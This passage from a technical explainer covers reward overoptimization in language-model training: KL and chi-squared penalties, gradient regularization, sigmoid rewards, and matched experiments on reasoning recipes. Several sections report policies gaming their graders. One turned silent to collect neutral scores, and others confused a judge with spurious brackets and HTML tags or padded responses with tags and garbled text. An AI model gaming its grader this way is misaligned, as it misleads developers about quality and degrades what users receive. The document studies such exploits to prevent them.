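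Suppose people never do a certain thing, and the predictor gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches their behaviour. The KL divergence of people's behaviour from the predictor is 0.01 nats, so it is a very good predictor. A policy identical to the predictor has a KL penalty of zero. Yet the policy's KL divergence from people's behaviour is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what people never do.

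Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data. An explanation that takes $L$ bits to write as a program starts with weight $2^{-L}$. Any explanation of how people behave can be modified so that behaviour stays the same until some event happens and then switches to whatever earns nearly the highest reward. If the event has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well. If the change adds $\Delta$ bits, the modified version keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.

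A policy that makes the same switch therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats, or about 14 nats when $\Delta$ is 20 bits. This limit applies to the total over the rest of the policy's existence. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

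They looked for the same effect in a real model. A policy based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher talking to the original Mixtral, which played the student and also served as the reference policy. The reward was a small classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but it either became negligible once the policy found a good strategy or was so strong that the policy never learned. They then built the policy so that its KL divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

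With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, because once the silence was established, the reference policy also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same, but less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

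Clipping could not have prevented this, because the ratings already lay between 0 and 1. The policy gained by collecting more ratings, as with the process rewards for mathematics.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the trained policy was further from the people who produced the data than from the reference policy that imitates them. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget the same, silent turns did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average KL divergence per token stays low.

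No real system can run Solomonoff induction, and the experiment confirms only part of the argument. Silence was a simple strategy, but the theorem also relies on reward-maximizing strategies being simple in general, which the experiment didn't test.

One proposed alternative is a more pessimistic reference policy, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of people's behaviour assigns to it. If three explanations give an action 10%, 2% and 0%, the reference probability is 0%, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference can take that action. When the explanations assign different probabilities, the reference probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit measured from this reference is at least as strict as one measured from the people.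 Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference at the scale of a language model.

### Chi-squared penalties

Choosing a different measure of distance can also make a penalty stricter toward rare behaviour. (It can make things worse, too. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the total probability moved, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely.) KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

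$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

If the reference policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 responses and the trained policy uses it half the time, the KL divergence is 2.76 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 249. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of a million, the KL divergence is only 0.0017 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

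Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this measure. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the reference policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy then equals $r$ times the gold reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of any quantity with a standard deviation of 1 by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the largest possible contribution of the remainder gives

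$$\text{gold gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, gold reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. The theorem doesn't require errors to be independent of quality, and it covers heavy-tailed scores as long as their standard deviation is finite.

The guarantee disappears quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. For a KL divergence of $K$ nats, the chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{K} - 1$, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward would then have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the theorem ruled out a fall in gold reward.

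Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on several tasks, using the best coefficient for each. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs for two of these tasks. In the first, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward for a language model. In the second, a simulated system gave insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy reward put too much weight on saving money.

| Training | Language model | Insulin, thousands |
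|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |

For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL-penalized runs. But the chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results from run to run and worked over a wider range of coefficients.

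In the insulin task, whether the penalty applied to changes in the policy's actions or in the situations it reached mattered far more than which divergence was used. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the individual actions, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reaches prevents this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

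*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$ with $z + \ln z$, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If the reward ranges from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by about $e^{R/\text{beta}}$. With the added penalty, the factor is at most of the order of $1 + R/\text{beta}$. For a reward range of 1 and a beta of 0.1, these expressions come to about 22,000 and 11.

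The next table applies both penalties to an exploit with a bonus of 1, again with a beta of 0.1.

| Exploit's share under the reference policy | Best policy, KL penalty | Best policy, KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | 72% |

The added KL penalty almost eliminates the rare exploits, but the common one still spreads to most responses. The penalty would suppress a rare excellent answer as strongly as it suppresses a rare exploit.

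Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a grader that lacks data. Half the time, a reference policy gives a decent answer worth 0.5. It also gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and one worth 0, each with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. All other answers are worth 0. The comparisons may well include neither rare answer, and the grader may then score the bad one as if it were the good one.

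With 1,000 comparisons and a beta of 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the bad answer 96% of the time, while the chi-squared version gives it 0.5% of the time. Raising the KL penalty's beta to 0.145, the best value in this example, brings average quality to 0.470, still below the 0.497 that the chi-squared version reaches at a beta of 0.05. The researchers also prove that, with a suitable beta, the chi-squared method nearly matches any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

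### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

The gradient regularization that Ackermann and colleagues propose doesn't measure distance from a reference policy at all. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy or the response greatly changes the score. If real quality changes smoothly, two similar responses can't deserve very different scores, so the grader must be wrong about at least one. Their method therefore maximizes

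$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that the score is changing steeply, so the penalty favours flat regions.

The program estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, and computing the gradient again on the same responses. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters because generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

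The table shows win rate against reference responses on AlpacaFarm and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. During training on GSM8K, a small language model that could see the correct answer judged the solutions.

| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
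| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller mathematics model learned to confuse the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as this exploitation began, which supports the idea of sharp peaks. On AlpacaFarm, the gradient penalty's advantage was clearest when the reward model was inaccurate. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts there, so the win rates can't reveal any of its biases that the policies learned to satisfy.

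The same work also tested repeatedly resetting the reference policy, which in theory has the same effect as a smaller beta. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, however, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed beta matched their gold score. The researchers think this is because training continued in each round after the reward had levelled off. During that time the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The theory describes only the policy that training would eventually reach, but the benefit seems to come from how training proceeds before then. Resets also helped two of the other three models tested, but made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

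The mathematical argument for gradient regularization assumes continuous actions and a smooth measure of real quality, and neither assumption strictly holds for text. The method also offers no protection against a grader error that is spread over a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could steer a policy toward such a region, though they know of no grader that has one. A judge's preference for longer answers may be an example, since padding can raise the score almost regardless of how it is worded.

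## What the limits cost in useful learning

Each of these limits can also hold back real improvement. This is easiest to see with a grader that is always right, because any learning the limit prevents would have been useful.

### A better answer on the flat part of the sigmoid

Suppose a policy writes some answers that score 4 points above the reference response and others that score 5 points above it, and the higher-scoring answers really are better. Under the raw score, they earn 1 extra point. PAR's sigmoid turns the two leads into rewards of 0.982 and 0.993, a difference of only 0.011. Going from a lead of 0 to a lead of 1 adds 0.231, about 20 times as much.

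If the reference policy writes one of the better answers for every nine of the others, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives their new share of the two kinds:

| Reward | Extra reward for a better answer | Share of better answers, beta of 0.1 | Share of better answers, beta of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 99.96% | almost 100% |
| Sigmoid | 0.011 | 11% | 26% |
| Ceiling at a lead of 4 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

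Training with the sigmoid and a beta of 0.1 barely favors the better answers. Even so, PAR and the raw score reached about the same peak quality in Fu and colleagues' PPO runs, probably because their reward model was unreliable at high leads and there was little real improvement to lose. With a more accurate grader, the sigmoid would give up more real improvement.

Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the sigmoid's shrinking of the gap between leads of 4 and 5 if a group contains only those leads. But a single weak answer in the group brings the shrinking back. With leads of 0, 4 and 5, the best answer's advantage exceeds the second best's by 0.46 on the raw scores and by only 0.05 after the sigmoid.

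### Low reward variance slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an accurate grader can still be bad to learn from if it gives similar scores to everything the policy writes. They measure how much the scores differ with reward variance, the variance in scores across a policy's responses to a prompt.

They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

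$$C \times (\text{reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the gain, beta, the maximum response length and the network. The bound applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and so are the higher-order derivatives that could otherwise make it grow quickly.

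In the example, suppose half the answers have a lead of 4 and half a lead of 5. The variance is 0.25 on the raw scores and about 0.00003 after the sigmoid. If $C$ stays the same, the minimum time becomes about 20 times longer. The actual slowdown can be greater than that, because with only these two answers, the gradient toward the better one is 89 times smaller.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate. In practice, an optimizer such as Adam may offset some of the slowdown, but prompts where the policy is already far ahead still contribute much less than the others.

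To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward, which ranks all responses in the same order but gives them scores that are closer together. The table shows four of the seven graders, with their rewards normalized to a common scale. Accuracy is the share of pairs of the policy's own responses that a grader ranks correctly.

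| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved real quality much more slowly than the less accurate graders did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83, while accuracy alone correlated negatively with that gain. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they cover so few graders. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

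The experiment didn't include clipping or a sigmoid. But compressing the gold reward is similar to applying a sigmoid to a good grader's scores, since both keep the order of the responses and shrink the differences between their scores. A sigmoid would therefore probably slow learning in a similar way wherever most of a policy's responses fall on the flat part of the curve.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several language models and found that the best reward model varied with the language model. A reward ceiling that rarely affects a weak policy may likewise remove the differences in reward that a stronger policy would learn from.

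### Ties and coarse scores

If a ceiling gives every sample in a group the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from that group. The same can happen without a ceiling when the grader only marks answers right or wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes this problem in mathematics training. As the policy improved, it answered more prompts correctly in every sample. Those prompts contributed no gradient, which made each update smaller and noisier.

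Ties are common on hard problems too. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight responses in a group fail. With 16 responses, the number that *DAPO* uses, the chance is 44%.

To avoid ties, the recipe keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both right and wrong answers. The researchers added their changes one at a time, and this last one raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 42 to 50, though the gain might have been different in another order. When a reward ceiling causes the ties, the filter can discard the tied groups, but it can't recover the differences between the good and excellent answers in them.

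More finely graded scores can help even when only exact success matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for models that look up answers, using three random seeds. One reward gives credit only when the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Another, token F1, gives partial credit for words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even when the researchers measured success by exact matches, and the gains came from token F1.

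A coarse score can still work well. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and performance kept improving. They warn that more complicated rewards leave room for exploitation. Partial credit makes learning easier, but it also gives the policy more ways to earn reward without solving the task.

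### Why reasoning recipes dropped the KL penalty

Many developers have decided that the drawbacks of a KL penalty outweigh its benefits for reasoning models. These models learn largely from mathematics and programming problems, where a program called a verifier compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code on tests. Several training recipes from 2025 omit the penalty, and their developers gave three reasons.

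The strongest reason to drop the KL penalty applies when a rule checks the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward model learns from responses close to the reference policy's, and the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. A rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so the paper's algorithm, Dr. GRPO, sets the penalty's coefficient, beta, to zero. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument for training that rewards short, correct answers, because a program can also measure length exactly.

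Another reason for dropping the KL penalty is that a reasoning model has to change a lot. *DAPO* calls the penalty unnecessary because a policy that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, observes that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty. That observation alone is a weak argument, because the penalty's coefficient may be too small to matter. With an unreliable grader, that would be a reason to raise the coefficient.

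The remaining reason is that computing the penalty requires a copy of the reference policy, which takes memory and compute. *Magistral* describes this overhead as unjustified.

Some recipes kept the KL penalty. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a final model trained with a penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two more recipes without the penalty, SRPO and MiMo, but also two that kept it and reported substantial improvements, Light-R1 and Logic-RL.

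### What matched runs show

Recipes that succeed without a KL penalty show that it isn't required for good results, but not that removing it helped. *DAPO* improved its AIME score from 30 to 50 with five changes, but didn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. *Magistral* changed the loss, the normalization and the ratio limits along with the penalty.

Matched runs are better evidence, because they differ only in the penalty. Hu and colleagues ran such a comparison, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports one for a later reasoning model. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) includes one on a small model, and *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tests the penalty on questions about space and distance. The newest and largest comparison is in *Ring-Zero* (2026), for which Tang, Cao and colleagues trained models to reason without any human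 examples.

| Matched runs | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Best accuracy and longest answers without a penalty; penalties in the loss and in the reward both slowed training |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 7 billion parameters | A beta of 0.001 pulled the policy back almost to the reference |
| *Self-Aligned Reward* | 1.7 billion parameters | Little difference with any of three rewards |
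| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | vision and language | Training easily collapsed without a penalty; a beta of 0.0001 prevented this |
| Tang and colleagues | 104 billion parameters | Reward crashed without a penalty and rose steadily with it |

The Skywork result is the clearest case of lost learning. Its developers trained with the penalty in a first stage, then continued from the same checkpoint with and without it. With the penalty, the KL divergence quickly fell toward zero, so the policy gave up much of the distance it had already covered. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, its AIME score levelled off as well. (Resetting the reference to the new checkpoint would have avoided this particular pull.)

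Tang and colleagues' runs collapsed mainly because of rounding differences, not the grader. One program generated the responses and another computed the updates, and the two gave the same text slightly different probabilities. Without the KL penalty, this gap grew until the reward crashed. Runs with the standard probability ratio collapsed within about 800 steps, while runs with a ratio corrected for the mismatch stayed stable. The KL penalty can therefore be useful even with a perfect verifier, as a safeguard against numerical problems.

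Tang and colleagues used the KL penalty only in the first stage of reinforcement learning for their trillion-parameter model. They then trained the original model on shortened versions of the resulting solutions and continued reinforcement learning without the penalty, because they expected it to restrict exploration. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 87.3% to 91.6% in this later stage. The stage also changed how the loss treats long answers, so the improvement doesn't show how much the penalty had limited learning.

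In these experiments, the penalty's value seems to depend on how unstable training was without it. The penalty slowed learning or made little difference when training was already stable, but even a tiny coefficient prevented a collapse when it wasn't.

### Some of the cost may come from the estimator

A beta of 0.001 had a surprisingly strong effect in the Skywork runs. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that always solves it needs a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At that beta, the penalty for this divergence is less than 0.005, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1.

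Real training also changes wording, length and style in ways that add KL divergence without adding reward, so the actual penalty is higher. The KL estimator may also be part of the problem. Skywork used k3 in the loss, and k3's gradient multiplier is $1 - 1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the policy's probability for a token divided by the reference policy's. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the multiplier is −499. With a beta of 0.001, one such token pulls the policy toward the reference with a strength of 0.5, comparable to an ordinary advantage. The correct multiplier, $\ln \rho$, gives a pull of 0.006. The policy rarely produces such tokens, but each one can disrupt an update.

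*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, blames this behaviour of k3 for noisy updates and unstable training. Its developers fixed it by multiplying k3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio equals 1 for fresh responses, but it still changes the gradient, because it depends on the policy. The multiplier becomes

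$$k_3 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right) = \left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1 + \ln \rho\right) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right) = \ln \rho,$$

which is the correct one.

An experiment with k3 in the loss therefore measures how much a flawed penalty reduces useful learning, and a correct penalty might reduce it less. The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, since Hu and colleagues also found that putting the penalty in the reward, where the usual estimate has the correct gradient, slowed training.

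### Verifiers and judges need different penalties

The grader-error argument for dropping the KL penalty doesn't apply to a reward model or a model judge, because their accuracy depends on the policy's outputs, as the rubric experiments showed. The success of reasoning recipes with beta set to zero therefore doesn't show whether that setting is safe with such a grader.

Experiments with imperfect graders have given mixed results, so it is unclear whether a strong KL penalty is worth the lost learning when a judge grades the task. A developer who drops the penalty for such a task needs evidence from that task.

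*DeepSeek-V3.2* treats the strength of the KL penalty as a choice for each domain, reporting that different domains benefit from different strengths and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. It presents this as practical experience, which is weaker evidence than a matched comparison. Its developers trained on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single stage. Rules supplied the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, while a generative reward model scored general requests using a rubric for each prompt. The reported differences between domains are what one would expect if the penalty's benefit depends on how often the grader is wrong.

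The distinction between verifiers and judges isn't absolute, because a verifier is exact only about what it checks. In one of Tang and colleagues' runs, the format rule didn't require the response to end after the answer, and the policy learned to add endless garbled text. A stricter rule fixed this. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, some responses left the reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the policy filled it with extra formatting tags. Flaws like these are easy to describe, so a developer can often fix them with a better rule instead of restraining the policy on every prompt.

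*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training with both kinds of reward. As its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained, the KL divergence from the reference grew gradually, while the rewards for mathematics, instruction following and general quality all rose. A policy can evidently improve while it drifts. But these are training rewards, so they can't show whether an independent judge would have seen the same improvement in general quality.

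### Does the penalty preserve other skills?

Developers also use the KL penalty to keep a model from forgetting what it could already do. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence on a prompt is $K$ nats, the probability of any particular kind of response changes by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. For example, if the reference policy translates a sentence correctly 80% of the time and the divergence on that prompt is 0.02 nats, the trained policy still succeeds at least 70% of the time. At 2 nats, the inequality allows a change of up to 100 percentage points, so it no longer guarantees any success rate.

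The guarantee applies only to prompts where the divergence is small, and the penalty measures divergence only on training prompts. A policy trained on mathematics with a strong KL penalty can still change how it translates, because the same parameters produce both. Keeping the policy close to the reference model on mathematics may also keep it close on translation, but the inequality doesn't imply that it will.

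Two recipes without a penalty kept their other skills surprisingly well:

- *Magistral* reports that reinforcement learning on text alone maintained or improved the model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call functions.
- The largest model of Hu and colleagues scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3 before training. On a harder version of the test, it rose from 55.1 to 74.4.

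Both results come from whole training recipes, so they show that forgetting isn't inevitable without a penalty, but not how much a penalty would have preserved. Benchmarks with short answers can also miss losses in style or judgment. Part of the gain on the harder test may come from better reasoning, which could hide some loss of knowledge.

Another protection, used in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, is to train all the domains together instead of one after another. The developers say this avoids the severe forgetting common in multi-stage training. Keeping prompts for a skill in the training mix rewards that skill directly, while a KL penalty preserves both good and bad behavior from the reference policy.

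### A KL penalty can still narrow a policy's answers

The penalty preserves some of the reference policy's variety, but the amount depends on beta. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by two methods equally often, and the grader gives them rewards of 1.00 and 0.95. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy uses the better-scoring method 62% of the time. With a beta of 0.01, it does so 99.3% of the time. Weak penalties are common in practice, so even a policy that perfectly optimizes the penalized objective can have almost no variety.

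If the two methods earn the same reward, the KL penalty keeps their original ratio. A correct method that the reference policy uses in 1% of its solutions therefore stays at 1%, even when a second approach would be useful.

The usual KL penalty, which uses reverse KL divergence, also does little to prevent the loss of a rare method. Suppose the reference policy uses an unusual method 5% of the time, and training reduces this to 0.1%. The reverse KL divergence is only 0.046 nats, and would reach only 0.051 if the method disappeared. The forward KL divergence is 0.148 nats and grows without limit as the method's share approaches zero. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes forward KL and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence to prevent a collapse of diversity in training with verifiers.

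Variety matters when a user or program can try several times, and researchers measure success in this setting with pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) models reasoning as a chain of random steps and derives conditions under which PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty do strictly worse on pass@K than a regularized alternative. Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while single-attempt accuracy kept improving, so from that point the policy was mostly becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve.

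The comparison of runs with and without a KL penalty is direct evidence that the penalty can protect variety. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, stayed high enough for exploration with the penalty and collapsed without it. But the numerical mismatch was also growing in the run without the penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment how much variety a stable run would have lost.

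Recipes without a KL penalty can preserve variety by adjusting PPO's limit on the probability ratio. With the usual limit of 0.2, the objective stops improving once a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. *DAPO* raises only the upper limit, to 0.28, and found that this increased entropy and added 2 points on AIME. *Magistral* uses an upper limit between 0.26 and 0.28 and reports that careful tuning was crucial for stability.

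Because forward KL also leaves more room for rare exploits, it is easier to justify with an exact verifier than with a model judge.

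## Choosing ceilings, coefficients and stopping points

Developers usually find the right strength for a limit by trial, because it depends on the grader's errors, which they can't see from the proxy reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, compared human ratings for different KL coefficients. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

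Those values don't carry over to other reward models, because the effect of a given beta depends on the scale of the scores. Sometimes no value works well. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which trains language models on arithmetic puzzles, a strong KL penalty hindered learning from a reward model, while a weak one let performance drop.

### Measuring where the two scores part

The most direct way to set a limit is to watch the proxy and gold rewards diverge in a trial run:

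1. Set aside some prompts and a better grader, either a stronger judge or people. Neither plays any part in training.
2. Train with a weak limit or none, continue until quality has clearly fallen, and save checkpoints along the way.
3. Have every checkpoint answer the held-out prompts. Score the answers with both graders, and record the KL divergence from the original model.
4. Find the point where the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward stops.
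5. Set the ceiling, KL coefficient or stopping point a little before it, train again, and check the result on new prompts.

Sampling noise limits how precisely that point can be located. A measured win rate of 70% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points with 200 prompts and 1.4 with 1,000. The checkpoint with the highest measured score likely scored that high partly by chance, so the last step needs new prompts. Since overshooting the peak usually does more harm than undershooting it, a sensible choice is the earliest checkpoint that isn't clearly worse than the best one.

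### What the better grader costs

Suppose a developer grades 1,000 responses at each of six checkpoints with a judge that costs 20 times as much per response as the training judge. Those 6,000 gradings cost as much as 120,000 by the training judge. A run of 600 steps with 512 responses per step needs about 307,000 gradings by the training judge, so grading the checkpoints adds 39% to the grading cost. The trial run itself may cost far more.

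Human ratings are more expensive still. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, describe collecting fresh ratings throughout training and stopping when they decline as simple but expensive. People also disagree a lot. In Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers picked the same best response out of four only about 60% of the time, and they agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summarization comparisons. (Guessing would give 25%.)

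During training, Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers two responses from the original model and two from the current policy to measure how often labelers preferred the policy's responses. They could then add the same ratings to the reward model's training data, because they used each rating to evaluate only the policy that was current when it was collected.

### When both graders make the same mistake

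A held-out judge can reveal a decline that the training judge misses, as the rubric experiments with two judges showed. But it can also share some of the training judge's errors, in which case its scores peak later than actual quality does.

To see how much this matters, take the earlier best-of-n example, where real quality gains $d - 0.25d^2$ and peaks at 4 nats. (Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence.) Suppose the proxy gains $d$, so the training grader's error is $0.25d^2$. A held-out judge that shares a fraction $s$ of this error measures a gain of

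$$d - 0.25(1 - s)\,d^2,$$

which peaks at $d = 2/(1-s)$. If the judge shares a quarter of the error, its curve peaks at 7.1 nats, where 89% of the best real gain remains. If it shares half, its curve peaks at 16 nats, where the real gain is zero. If it shares all of the error, its curve never turns down.

Human evaluators can also share a reward model's errors. The summarization policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The reward model had learned from the same pool of labelers, and the researchers call evaluating with that pool "perilous". Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their experiments, which can't capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

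A developer can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different model family, giving it different instructions, and getting ratings from people who didn't label the training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. These steps don't guarantee independent errors, so someone should also read a sample of the responses, especially those where the proxy score rose most.

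### Steering toward a KL target

Once the measurement has produced a KL budget, the training program has to keep the policy within it. A fixed beta does this unreliably. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence $D^*$ and let the program adjust beta:

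$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t - D^*}{D^*},\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \text{beta}_{t+1} = \text{beta}_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the measured KL divergence and $e_t$ is the relative error, which the program clips to between -0.2 and 0.2. One of their experiments used a target of 8 nats. At 8.4 nats the error is 0.05, so beta rises by 0.5%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so beta rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update.

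The small steps keep beta from changing abruptly, but they make the controller slow. Doubling beta takes at least 35 updates, and raising it tenfold takes at least 117. If the policy moves away quickly, beta keeps rising until the divergence is back at the target, and by then it may be much too high. This might explain a run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where PPO with an adaptive controller started at a beta of 0.05 and its reward began to drop midway. The researchers say the policy had moved so far that the KL penalty dominated the reward.

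The initial beta therefore still matters. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched for a value between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because higher divergences had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

A KL target has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the scores. If a new reward model gives scores twice as large, the controller eventually doubles beta. But the target doesn't measure real quality, and a policy can use the whole KL budget to learn an exploit.

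### Resetting the reference policy

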